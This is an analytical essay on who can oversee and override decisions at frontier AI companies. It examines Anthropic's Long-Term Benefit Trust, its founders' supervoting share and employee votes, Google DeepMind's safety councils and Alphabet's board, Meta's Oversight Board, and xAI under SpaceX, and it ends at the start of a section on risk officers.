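The Trust has not had all five trustees since Matheny left in December 2023. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, records that three remained after Christiano left in April 2024. The Trust fell back to three members twice in 2026, most recently between August and October. If trustees decide by simple majority, two of them could have chosen most of Anthropic's board when there were only three.

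Anthropic's board, which included founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, chose the first five trustees after what the company described as a year-long search. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement might help preserve the mission, or might raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

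The founders' choice of the first trustees is weak evidence about their motives, because someone has to choose a new body's first members, and founders who wanted a real check on themselves would have done the same. The choice also has less direct effect now, since Shah is the only one of the original five still serving.

Under the 2023 terms, trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views. Anthropic (2026) described the same practice when it announced Cuéllar's appointment, saying that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Trustees can reject the advice, but because they work part-time and have no recruiting staff, they might rely heavily on suggestions from people who know the field and talk to them often. An appointment that the chief executive had opposed would be good evidence against such reliance,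 but none has come to light.

Cuéllar's departure raises a more specific worry, that the hope of a job at Anthropic could influence trustees. When he became a trustee in January, he planned to return to Stanford University in the summer. In August he left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company in his seven months as a trustee. However, a ban on owning shares does not stop a trustee from hoping for a job, and his move showed his former colleagues that such jobs exist. A rule that trustees must wait a year or two before joining the company would reduce this temptation, but it would also put off some candidates.

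The Trust's control over the board has also weakened an ordinary protection by making Anthropic a controlled company, which is exempt from having a fully independent nominating committee. That committee normally proposes new directors. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, found that Anthropic was using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board, on the committee. The trustees keep the final say over their own four board seats, so the exemption matters more for the other three.

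### Breadth and expertise in AI safety

Critics complain that no trustee specialises in alignment. Christiano had been the Trust's best-known alignment researcher. In August or later, when Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke were the only trustees, Kingston wrote that foreign policy and economic disruption seemed well represented but that loss of control over AI did not. He added that Bernanke had at least endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction.

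After Stubbs joined, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This criticism has some merit. In the S-1, Anthropic listed AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, ahead of national security, public policy and social enterprise, but the four trustees at the time had built their careers in global health, security policy, economics and physics.

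Anthropic defends the breadth of the trustees' expertise as deliberate. It argued in January that advanced AI would affect global health, international security and society as a whole, so the Trust should draw on people who know those subjects. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it stressed his work on financial crises and said it expected him to help it anticipate AI's effects on workers. Shah made a similar case for Cuéllar, saying the Trust needed leaders who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between countries.

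Stubbs's appointment partly answers the critics. He can read a technical report, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, and has written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which few physicists had expected. Daniela Amodei told Kahn that he had followed the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". That habit would be useful in judging reassuring test results, though he would still have to learn which tests to trust.

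Trustees from outside the field, such as an astrophysicist or a retired central banker, are also less likely to face conflicts of interest. Many alignment researchers work for AI companies, used to work for them or may want to, and the rest often advise governments on the same companies. Both of the original trustees whom critics regarded as AI safety experts left within a year, Matheny to avoid a possible conflict and Christiano for a government post. Christiano has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

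How much the gap matters depends on what the trustees do. They mainly need sound judgment of people to choose good directors, and a mixed group may be better at that than a panel of specialists. But they need someone who understands safety evaluations to tell whether a director is right to be alarmed by one. The directors could supply that knowledge, but the four the Trust has apparently chosen came from software, entertainment, government and medicine. The trustees' mix of backgrounds would be easier to defend if they had given the fourth of those seats to an alignment researcher.

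Staff could do some of the same work. Critics have suggested that the Trust employ its own technical experts, or receive reports from an alignment researcher whom Anthropic could not dismiss. In the economic model of oversight, this would raise the trustees' own chance of learning that something was wrong. It would also cost Anthropic very little compared with training a model.

### What the trustees are entitled to know

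The Trust has fairly broad formal rights to information. According to Morley and colleagues, an agreement with the company lets trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

The exception for customer confidentiality is sensible, but it could be broad. Records of how people misuse a model, for example, consist largely of customers' conversations. The trustees could ask for a summary or for records without names, but it would then matter who prepared them. The agreement also makes the Trust dependent on the company for resources, so trustees who wanted a second opinion on one of the company's safety tests would have to ask the company for money to pay for it.

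A right to request information also helps only people who know what to request. The charter partly addresses this by requiring Anthropic to warn the Trust before taking certain actions. loops gives two examples from the charter in force before the listing: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. The warning is presumably meant to let the Trust's directors intervene in time.

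The notice can be short. An earlier version of the charter gave the Trust five calendar days' notice before a transfer of shares with at least half of the votes. That is enough time to call an emergency board meeting and explain the problem to the directors, but hardly enough to recruit a new director, which is another reason for the trustees to keep all four seats filled.

Neither example covers product launches, which are usually the main concern of people worried about safety. In 2025 Anthropic addressed launches through its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. It consulted the Trust about changes to the policy and sent trustees its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it, when an objection could still have an effect. But the board approves the policy, so this practice is easier to change than a right in the charter.

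Zico Kolter can attend OpenAI's board meetings, but Morley and colleagues describe no such right for Anthropic's trustees. The trustees can learn what Anthropic's board discussed from the directors they elected, if those directors are willing to tell them.

Outsiders know less about the Trust's powers than about OpenAI's restructuring agreements, most of which are public. As of early October 2026, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate Voting Agreement, to which the charter implied the Trust was a party. The Voting Agreement might require the Trust to elect directors in certain ways, as loops pointed out. That is speculation about an unseen contract, and such agreements are common among investors in private companies. Still, a promise to support particular candidates would limit the Trust's otherwise free choice of four directors.

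### The board's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board also has a committee on safety and risk. Its members at the time of the S-1 filing were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL. Hastings, the Trust's other remaining director, was the board's lead independent director.

Neither member has a background in AI safety research, but Narasimhan has relevant experience. He trained as a doctor and runs a very large company that must show regulators a drug is safe before selling it. No regulator in the United States yet requires this of a new AI model. Running the company may limit his time for the committee, which has little spare capacity with only two members. Neither member can outvote the other if they disagree.

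KSL reported who belonged to the committee but not what it could decide, so its powers are harder to establish than its membership. Delaware law would let the board give it any role from reading reports to vetoing releases, but a veto that rested only on a board resolution would be easier to withdraw than the one OpenAI's committee has.

The committee members' positions are more secure than the committee's powers. If the Trust elected both members, as seems likely, the ordinary Delaware rule prevents management and the founders from removing them from the board without cause. They can therefore oppose a launch without risking their seats, as long as the trustees support them. An employee who raised the same objection would not have this protection.

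## Who can override Anthropic's Trust

The trustees can protect a director who opposes a launch only while they keep their own powers, which have never been permanent. Before Anthropic listed in November 2026, large majorities of its stockholders could apparently change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Since then, Anthropic's seven co-founders and its employees appear to hold that power jointly.

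### The rules before the listing

Anthropic presented the Trust in 2023 as an experiment that might need changing. Its description, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, mentioned "failsafe" provisions that let supermajorities of stockholders alter the Trust over the trustees' objections, but Anthropic did not publish the size of those supermajorities. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had never shown that the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The objection was fair, because stockholders could override the Trust much more easily with 60% of the votes than with 95%.

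AI Lab Watch found some of the missing numbers in Anthropic's 2024 charter, which is a public record in Delaware. Stockholders could change the Trust's rights in the charter with 75% of the general votes, not counting the Trust's own. That threshold was due to rise to 85% a year after the Trust's powers fully phased in. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that relies on automated checks, dates the rise to November 2025.

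The founders could also override the Trust without 85% of all votes. This required approval from the holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock, half of the Series A preferred stock (sold to early investors) and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. The people the Trust oversees therefore had some of the power to override it well before the listing.

Either way, 75% of the directors also had to approve. On a five-member board that meant four directors, so the Trust's directors could block a change once there were two. But this requirement protected only the Trust's rights in the charter, and the unpublished trust agreement could also contain an override. AI Lab Watch suspected that Anthropic's "failsafe" description referred to that agreement, and thought the description would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to the charter.

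As of early October 2026, Anthropic's charter had no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust, according to loops. They could convert the Trust's Class T share into ordinary stock only if the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the Trust must be in the trust agreement, and presumed that some large majority of stockholders could use it. Outsiders still could not check whether this was true more than three years after the Trust's creation.

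Delaware's default rules protect the Trust, so any override has to be arranged in advance. Under the Delaware Code, the board must propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it. Holders of a class of stock also vote separately on any amendment that would harm that class's special rights. Without such an arrangement, the Trust could refuse to give up its power to elect directors.

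### The founders' share and the employees' votes

In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic wanted to insulate its leaders from outside shareholders. By September, the company was asking its shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The result was Class F stock, a single share that Anthropic planned to issue immediately before completing its share offering. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed on 20 November.

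The share belongs to the Founder LLC, whose initial members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. It carries 50.1% of the general votes, even if Anthropic sells more stock. Class A stock, which the public can buy, carries the other 49.9%. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but that both hold Class N stock, which has no general vote.

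The founders direct the Class F vote by majority, so four of the seven are enough. Without a majority, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder had left, the other six were divided three against three, and 60% of Class A votes favoured a proposal, then 60% of the Class F votes would favour it too. The Class A holders would in effect decide. The founders would still have some influence, because each owns about 240 million Class A shares and together they own roughly a tenth of the company.

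A founder can lose membership of the LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which republishes a Reuters report. The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Until then, each departure leaves its power with fewer people, and with three members left, two could direct 50.1% of the general vote. The Reuters report also mentions founders' "successors", so the arrangement could outlast the original seven.

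Anthropic created Class E stock for its other employees. It has no economic rights and, according to the Anthropic S-1, carries votes only on "certain limited matters". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes those matters as specified protections. The employees therefore have no general say in how the company is run but can have a say in whether its structure changes.

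### Which holders can override the Trust

Mowshowitz, whose published summary is the clearest on the listed company, writes that the founders can overrule the Trust "with the employees". Fortune (2026) had reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. The accounts differ largely because they describe different documents.

| Account | Basis | Who can override the Trust |
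|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | 2024 charter | Holders of 85% of general votes after the rise, or founders together with preferred stockholders; 75% of directors must also agree |
| Fortune | Structure in June 2026 | A supermajority of investors |
| loops | Charter in early October 2026 | Nobody under the charter alone; presumably a large majority of stockholders under the trust agreement |
| Mowshowitz | S-1 of 26 October 2026 | The founders together with the employees |

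Of these accounts, only Mowshowitz's covers the new share classes, so his answer is the best guide to the current position. It also explains why Anthropic would create a class of stock with no financial rights and almost nothing to vote on. Stokel-Walker similarly reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties.

On this reading, neither the founders nor the employees can override the Trust on their own. Public investors hold at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot override the Trust without the founders under any rule that requires a majority of that vote. If the old 85% threshold applied to the new shares, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes in addition to their own.

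Mowshowitz does not say what share of employees must vote for an override. If a bare majority is enough, the founders need to persuade only slightly more than half the staff. With a threshold of 85%, a fairly small group of worried employees could block an override. If the directors must also approve, as they had to under the 2024 charter, the Trust's four directors could refuse.

### Ways around the Trust

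The founders might be able to weaken the Trust without abolishing it. A chart in Zinner's article shows that one of the Trust's four board seats needs an additional approval, but not who gives it. Whoever does could withhold it and leave the Trust with three directors of its own choosing, one short of a majority.

Enlarging the board should not make it possible to outvote the Trust, because the S-1 entitles the Trust to a majority of the board's authorised members. Changing the bylaws is a more plausible route. The Delaware Code lets stockholders amend a company's bylaws, and bylaws can require more than a simple majority of directors for particular decisions. Unless Anthropic's charter prevents it, the founders might use their 50.1% to require five votes out of seven for dismissing the chief executive. The Trust's rights would then be intact but much less valuable, because a majority of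 four directors would no longer be enough to dismiss the chief executive.

The founders can also influence the selection of directors, because the controlled-company exemption lets Daniela Amodei sit on the nominating committee. She and her brother hold two of the three board seats outside the Trust's control, and the third director had not yet been named in September. She can help choose the candidate for that seat and then help direct the Founder LLC's vote. According to Zinner, the trustees must also give this committee advance notice when they appoint a new trustee. This gives management time to lobby against someone it dislikes, though it does not give the committee a veto.

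### After most of the founders have left

When the Class F share lapses, Class A holders will have all the general votes, but the Trust will still elect most of the board. Lichtenberg notes that the Trust's Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. That seems right about control of the board, but the founders' departure would also remove one of the two groups that can currently override the Trust. How secure the Trust is will depend on the rule that replaces theirs.

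The board will also become staggered, according to KSL, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Companies have used this arrangement against hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at one annual meeting. It could also hamper the Trust, because under the Delaware Code, stockholders can remove directors from a staggered board only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Without such an exception, the trustees would have to wait up to three years to replace a director who had disappointed them.

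Anthropic has planned for the loss of the Class T share. If the share ended up with someone who did not support the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions protect the mission less than the Trust does, because it is hard to sue directors for striking the wrong balance between that purpose and other interests.

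### If the Trust's directors tried to dismiss the chief executive

Suppose the Trust's directors decide that Dario Amodei is taking unacceptable risks, but the other founders disagree. The trustees cannot dismiss him, because the S-1 gives them no authority over day-to-day management. The Trust's directors would have to win a board vote.

The table assumes that an ordinary majority is enough and that the three directors outside the Trust's control support Amodei.

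| Situation | For and against dismissal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All seven directors vote | 4 to 3 | Amodei loses his job |
| One of the Trust's directors changes sides | 3 to 4 | He stays |
| One Trust seat is empty | 3 to 3 | He stays, unless someone breaks the tie |
| One Trust seat is empty and Amodei abstains | 3 to 2 | He loses his job |

An empty seat would also let the founders' side stop the vote by staying away. By default, Delaware requires a majority of all board seats for a valid meeting, which means four directors at Anthropic, so three Trust directors could not meet alone.

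If the dismissal passed, Amodei would still be a director, because the founders control the election to his seat and the Trust cannot remove him from it. He would probably also remain in the Founder LLC, because dismissal without cause is not among the reported grounds for losing membership. If the board said it was dismissing him for cause, he could lose his membership, depending on how the LLC's rules define "cause". If he left the LLC, four of the six remaining founders would have to agree on how to use the Class F share.

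The founders could not vote out the directors who had dismissed the chief executive, because only the Trust can remove its directors without cause. By default, stockholders as a whole can remove a director for cause, and the founders have most of the general votes. But an honest disagreement about the chief executive would hardly count as cause. A new bylaw would also come too late, since stockholders need notice of a meeting, while a board can dismiss someone in an afternoon.

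With enough Class E votes from employees, the founders could override the Trust, replace its directors and reinstate Amodei. In 2023, about nine in ten OpenAI staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return, but they could only threaten to leave. Similar support at Anthropic would meet almost any threshold, including 85%. The Trust's directors might therefore give way before a vote if they expected to lose it.

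The trustees could respond by replacing a director who wavered, and the board could appoint an interim chief executive and tell the staff why it had acted. OpenAI's directors explained very little in 2023. Anthropic's directors would have a stronger reason to explain themselves, because the employees they needed to persuade would also have votes.

The founders could threaten to start again at another company, but they would give up their votes at Anthropic if they left. Anyone who quit could lose their place in the LLC, and if five of the seven left, the Class F share would lapse after 90 days.

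Anthropic also has more money to survive a dispute than OpenAI had. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, while about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments comes due in the year after September 2026. Suppliers such as Google and AMD have promised more financing under conditional contracts, which could give them influence that their shares do not. There is no evidence that any supplier has used those contracts to pressure the company.

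No charter or contract can determine how employees would vote, how many would leave, or whether a credible successor would take the job during the dispute. OpenAI's directors misjudged these same questions.

### Should anyone be able to override the trustees?

The best argument for an override is that the trustees answer to almost nobody. They choose their own successors, and they can renew their one-year terms without limit. A court might stop trustees for breaking their legal duties, but not for poor judgment alone. According to Fortune, one paper rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's and identified the investors' ability to terminate the Trust as the key difference.

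The override power also has a practical justification. Nobody has run a company of this size under a trust like this, and some of the design will probably turn out to be wrong. If the trustees alone could approve changes, they could refuse to correct a mistake that favoured them.

The people who hold the override have conflicts of interest. The founders include the chief executive and the president, whom the Trust's directors are supposed to supervise. Employees work for those two executives, and many presumably own shares that would lose value in a long pause. The override can also weaken the Trust if no one uses it. Trustees who expect to lose a vote may choose milder directors, just as managers may scale back a launch they expect a safety committee to veto.

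The need for employees' consent still limits the founders. Some staff know far more about the models than the trustees do, and they could refuse to help abolish the Trust for profit's sake. This check is weakest when a popular chief executive and a confident staff agree to take a risk that alarms outsiders. The Trust's independence matters most in that situation, because it exists to represent people outside the company.

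Anthropic could keep an override but give others partial control over it. It could require a court to find that the trustees had failed in their purpose, or make the founders publish their reasons and wait several months before the employees voted. If the trustees were doing serious damage, a delay would give them time to do more. But it would also prevent the founders from using a few days of staff anger to remove the Trust.

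## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: oversight under a controlling owner

Anthropic's founders apparently need their employees' votes to override the Trust, but the people who control Google, Meta and xAI don't need employees' support. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold most of Alphabet's votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls the vote at Meta, and xAI is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

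### DeepMind's attempts to limit Google's control

DeepMind's founders tried to limit Google's power over the company before they sold it. Google paid $600 million for DeepMind in January 2014, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a feature in 1843 magazine that drew on 25 mostly anonymous sources. 9to5Google, summarising the feature, reports that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. The agreement stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind might create.

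If this account is right, the ethics board had a stronger right on paper than OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release but does not control the technology. But the board's control began only once AGI existed. People disagree about what counts as AGI, so Google and DeepMind could have argued for years over whether the contract applied. The board would also have had no such control over a dangerous model that fell short of AGI.

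DeepMind declined to name the board's members. All three of DeepMind's founders were rumoured to be on it. If they were, the board would have been a much better check on Google than on DeepMind. The description of the contract comes from one unnamed person familiar with the sale, so its exact terms are uncertain.

Two later bodies had narrower roles. DeepMind had a review panel for its health work, and in 2019 Google set up an outside advisory council on AI. Google dissolved the council within days, as a company can usually do with an advisory council it creates.

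DeepMind's leaders also negotiated with Google for more autonomy, proposing a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofits use. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Alphabet had called off the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory.

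DeepMind had the most bargaining power before the sale, when its founders could still refuse to sell. Afterwards, the founders had to ask their owner to give up some of its control, and the owner had little reason to agree. It is unclear whether the 2014 contract remained in force after these changes.

### Who can stop a Gemini release

Google's current oversight bodies are all internal, except for a committee of Alphabet's board. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes the forum that approves new models and a council on AGI that includes Alphabet directors. Google DeepMind (2025) described two other safety councils in April of that year.

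| Body | Who sits on it or leads it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Part of Google DeepMind; members not named in the report | Approves model releases |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Internal group, co-chaired by a Google DeepMind leader | Carries out internal reviews |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist | Analyses risks from AGI and recommends safety measures |
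| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Advises Alphabet's board and management on AGI |
| Risk and Compliance Committee | Three independent Alphabet directors | Oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks |

Of these bodies, only the Launch Review forum has a published right to approve a model, and that forum is part of the organisation that builds the models. The advisory councils may still have influence. For example, colleagues might hesitate to launch a model over Legg's objections because of his standing in the company. But no public record shows a council changing or delaying a release.

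Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon. Staff test a new model against these levels before its first external release. If it reaches one, they prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. "The appropriate governance function" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

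The framework does not name that function. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, criticises the framework's one-paragraph governance section for leaving out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. The commentary tentatively welcomes Google's decision to use one framework for both its own policy and its legal duties, whereas OpenAI has written a separate one for regulators.

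Whoever makes the decision has a lot of discretion. One factor Google DeepMind considers in judging the risk of misuse is whether other companies already offer similarly capable models with few safeguards. If they do, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model does not help much if criminals can use an equivalent one. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all.

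Google DeepMind's rules for internal use are stricter for some risks than for others. It requires approval before high-risk internal uses of models that could greatly speed up AI research or undermine human control. For models whose main risk is misuse, such as in cyberattacks, it requires deployment safeguards only when it releases them outside the company. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which began in internal tests, suggests that exempting internal use from these safeguards could be risky.

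### What reaches Alphabet's board

Page has 27.4% of the votes at Alphabet and Brin has 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Together they own only about 11% of the voting shares, but nearly all of theirs are Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide the matter with their 47.3%.

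Seven of the board's ten directors count as independent under stock exchange rules, including the chair, John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University. The other three are Page, Brin and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. Shareholders elect every director each year and can remove them without cause, so all seven independent directors need the founders' support, or at least their tolerance. Three of the seven have served since 2004 or earlier. Long service does not disqualify a director from counting as independent, but it gives people time to form the kind of friendship that troubled Delaware's courts in the Zynga case.

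Brin's position is especially awkward for oversight because he helps develop the models, sits on the board that oversees their development, and holds a quarter of the votes that elect its other members. He came out of retirement to help with Google's AI work, and *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind engineer who called him "incredibly hands-on".

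Alphabet created its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The committee has full access to the company's records, facilities and employees, and it can hire outside advisers without management's consent. It also reviews whether risk teams have enough staff. However, its published responsibilities are to review, monitor, investigate and recommend, and they do not include approving or stopping a model release. It met once in the last three months of 2025. Its three members also make up the entire audit committee, which met 13 times that year.

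Alphabet's full board keeps ultimate responsibility for AI. The company reports that directors regularly discuss AI strategy and receive an annual company-wide risk assessment. Some directors also hear about long-term risks through the AGI Futures Council. These channels suit strategy better than urgent decisions. Google DeepMind mentions "escalation procedures" in its framework but does not describe them, so outsiders cannot tell whether management must inform the board when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

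SHARE, a Canadian association that represents investors, urged Alphabet shareholders in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) to vote for writing AI oversight into the audit committee's charter. It argued that spreading the work over the full board and three committees diffuses accountability, and cited a survey that found 63% of S&P 100 companies had assigned AI oversight to a specific committee. SHARE also complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the audit committee's charter in October 2025, five years after adding them.

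Alphabet replied that AI affects many kinds of risk and that broad charters let its committees be "nimble and flexible". This is a reasonable argument for sharing the work among committees, but a board could still make one of them responsible for ensuring that the work is done. Even so, SHARE's proposal would have done little to restrain management, because the committee would have reviewed and discussed AI policies without the power to veto them.

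The proposal won only 3.7% of the votes in June 2026. It would have failed even without the founders' votes, since if both voted against it, roughly a tenth or less of the other votes supported it. Another proposal, to give every share an equal vote, received 31.1%. If the founders also opposed that one, about two-thirds of the other votes supported it, or more if turnout was low. Outside investors seem to care far more about their own voting rights than about which committee oversees AI, but they cannot win those rights without a founder's support.

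### The 2026 reorganisation

In August 2026 Google showed how easily a parent company can rearrange its subsidiary's leadership. Demis Hassabis, who had led DeepMind since co-founding it, stepped down as chief executive and became its chairman (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)). He also became Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for DeepMind.

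Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step" in a gradual trend. A Google spokesperson disagreed, saying DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. The engineers spoke anonymously after Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates and prominent colleagues had left, so frustration may have affected their views. Formally, though, DeepMind used to have its own chief executive and now has a senior vice president.

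Later that month Google planned to move about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation (DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026)). Global affairs handles lobbying and public policy. The team's work included testing models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studying chatbots' psychological effects on users, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

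Team members feared they would have less access to Gemini's developers and so would not know which questions to investigate. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but the company refused. Google answered that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would make them better able to inform the safety of its models.

Google had argued nearly the opposite in 2024, when it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". A team inside the laboratory learns about problems sooner but may find it harder to criticise the developers than a team outside it would. But global affairs is an odd place for an independent team, because the department's job is to present Google's case to governments. Whether the team can still test models well before their release would be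 better evidence than either side's predictions.

Employees have had little success in changing one of Google's most disputed AI decisions. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees later signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned in June after months of unsuccessful internal advocacy, and staff in London began seeking union recognition. Unlike the OpenAI staff who demanded Altman's return in 2023, the signatories were a small fraction of the workforce, and Google's other businesses would have continued without them.

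The Pentagon deal can be explained without founder control, because OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, signed a similar one. xAI also signed a similar deal, while Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule management, but only on whether individual posts are removed or left up. Its rulings on these cases are binding, while its recommendations on Meta's wider policies are advisory. A separate trust funds the board, so management cannot punish an unwelcome ruling simply by cutting the board's next budget.

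The Oversight Board compares well with Google's advisory councils on two of the five markers, resources and decision rights. It does not have to ask management for money each year, and Meta has promised to obey its rulings on individual cases. But a ruling on one post has very little effect on Meta's business. The policies behind thousands of such decisions matter much more, and Meta keeps the final say over them.

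The Oversight Board's binding power covers only content cases, so it does not extend to model releases. The board might recommend a policy on AI-generated images after reviewing a post that contains one, but by then the model that made the image would already be in use. SHARE points out that the charter of one of Meta's board committees gives directors formal oversight of generative AI. That committee can consider a much wider range of risks than the Oversight Board, but it is less independent of Zuckerberg, because his votes decide who sits on Meta's board.

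The Oversight Board shows that a controlling owner can accept binding decisions from outsiders. The same approach could work for AI if Meta gave an outside panel its own funding and a contractual right to delay a release. Meta would find this much harder to accept, since delaying a major model by a month could cost it far more than restoring a post.

### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI's merger into SpaceX placed its models under the board of a company that also has rockets and satellites to supervise. Directors with experience of spaceflight may understand testing and rare disasters better than most. They would still need someone to explain what a model evaluation can miss, and AI would have to compete for their time.

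The five markers would have to show whether anyone at SpaceX could refuse Musk. A safety committee with a written veto would be a weak check if he could replace its members after they used it. A risk officer whose job depended on him would be no more independent of him than Zynga's chief executive was of its founder. Staff and outside experts could still persuade Musk, but only while he was willing to listen.

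Public benefit status would add little protection at a company like this, because only stockholders can enforce it. An owner who chose the directors is unlikely to sue them for following his wishes, so enforcement would depend on outside investors with large enough stakes.

### Is a controlling owner easier to hold responsible?

Alphabet defends its share structure by saying it has provided long-term stability and the flexibility to lead in a competitive industry. A similar argument can be made about safety. A founder who cannot lose a shareholder vote could hold back a profitable model for a year without fearing for his position. He could also act within hours of learning about a danger, without waiting for a committee to meet, and he would be clearly responsible if he decided badly.

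The point about speed is convincing when the owner recognises the danger. A controlling founder has less to fear from investors than OpenAI's directors had in 2023, and can replace managers who resist. However, he is just as free to launch a model that alarms everyone else. The effect of his control on safety therefore depends mostly on his judgment and on what other people dare to tell him.

Founder control has not obviously freed Google from commercial pressure. When Kavukcuoglu took charge of DeepMind, he told staff that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to start a public benefit corporation. According to Axios, he explained that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. He was talking about scientific research rather than safety, but he evidently expected more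 freedom outside a listed company, even one whose founders hold most of the votes.

The claim about responsibility fits Google poorly. Page and Brin control the shareholder vote, Pichai runs the company, Kavukcuoglu runs DeepMind, and a forum approves the models. Google has not named the forum's members in its report. After an accident, each of these parties could blame another. The claim fits Meta and xAI better, because one person dominates each company. But knowing whom to blame helps only if someone can impose consequences, and shareholders cannot vote out an owner who has most of the votes.

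Shareholders can use the courts to change oversight even at a company with controlling founders. According to SHARE, shareholders sued over Alphabet's alleged failure to prevent anticompetitive behaviour, and in the 2025 settlement the company agreed to spend $500 million over ten years and to change how its board oversees compliance. The Risk and Compliance Committee came out of that settlement. But the lawsuit came only after investigations by American and European authorities. A lawsuit would be a slow remedy for a mistake with an AI model, and it would come after the harm.

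Alphabet's seven independent directors could outvote Page, Brin and Pichai and halt a release. If Page and Brin agreed with each other, they could replace those directors at the next annual meeting, if not sooner. But a delay of a few months might be enough to complete more tests or alert a regulator. The directors would first have to learn that there was a reason to halt the release, and they would have to be willing to lose their seats.

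## Whom AI risk officers report to

Directors can halt a dangerous release only if they hear about the danger in time. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the employees who test the models are the most likely to notice it, and their warnings usually pass through several managers before reaching anyone who can stop a launch. Risk officers in that chain are easier to ignore if the managers they may have to contradict also appoint them, set their pay and can dismiss them.

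### From a test result to a launch decision at OpenAI

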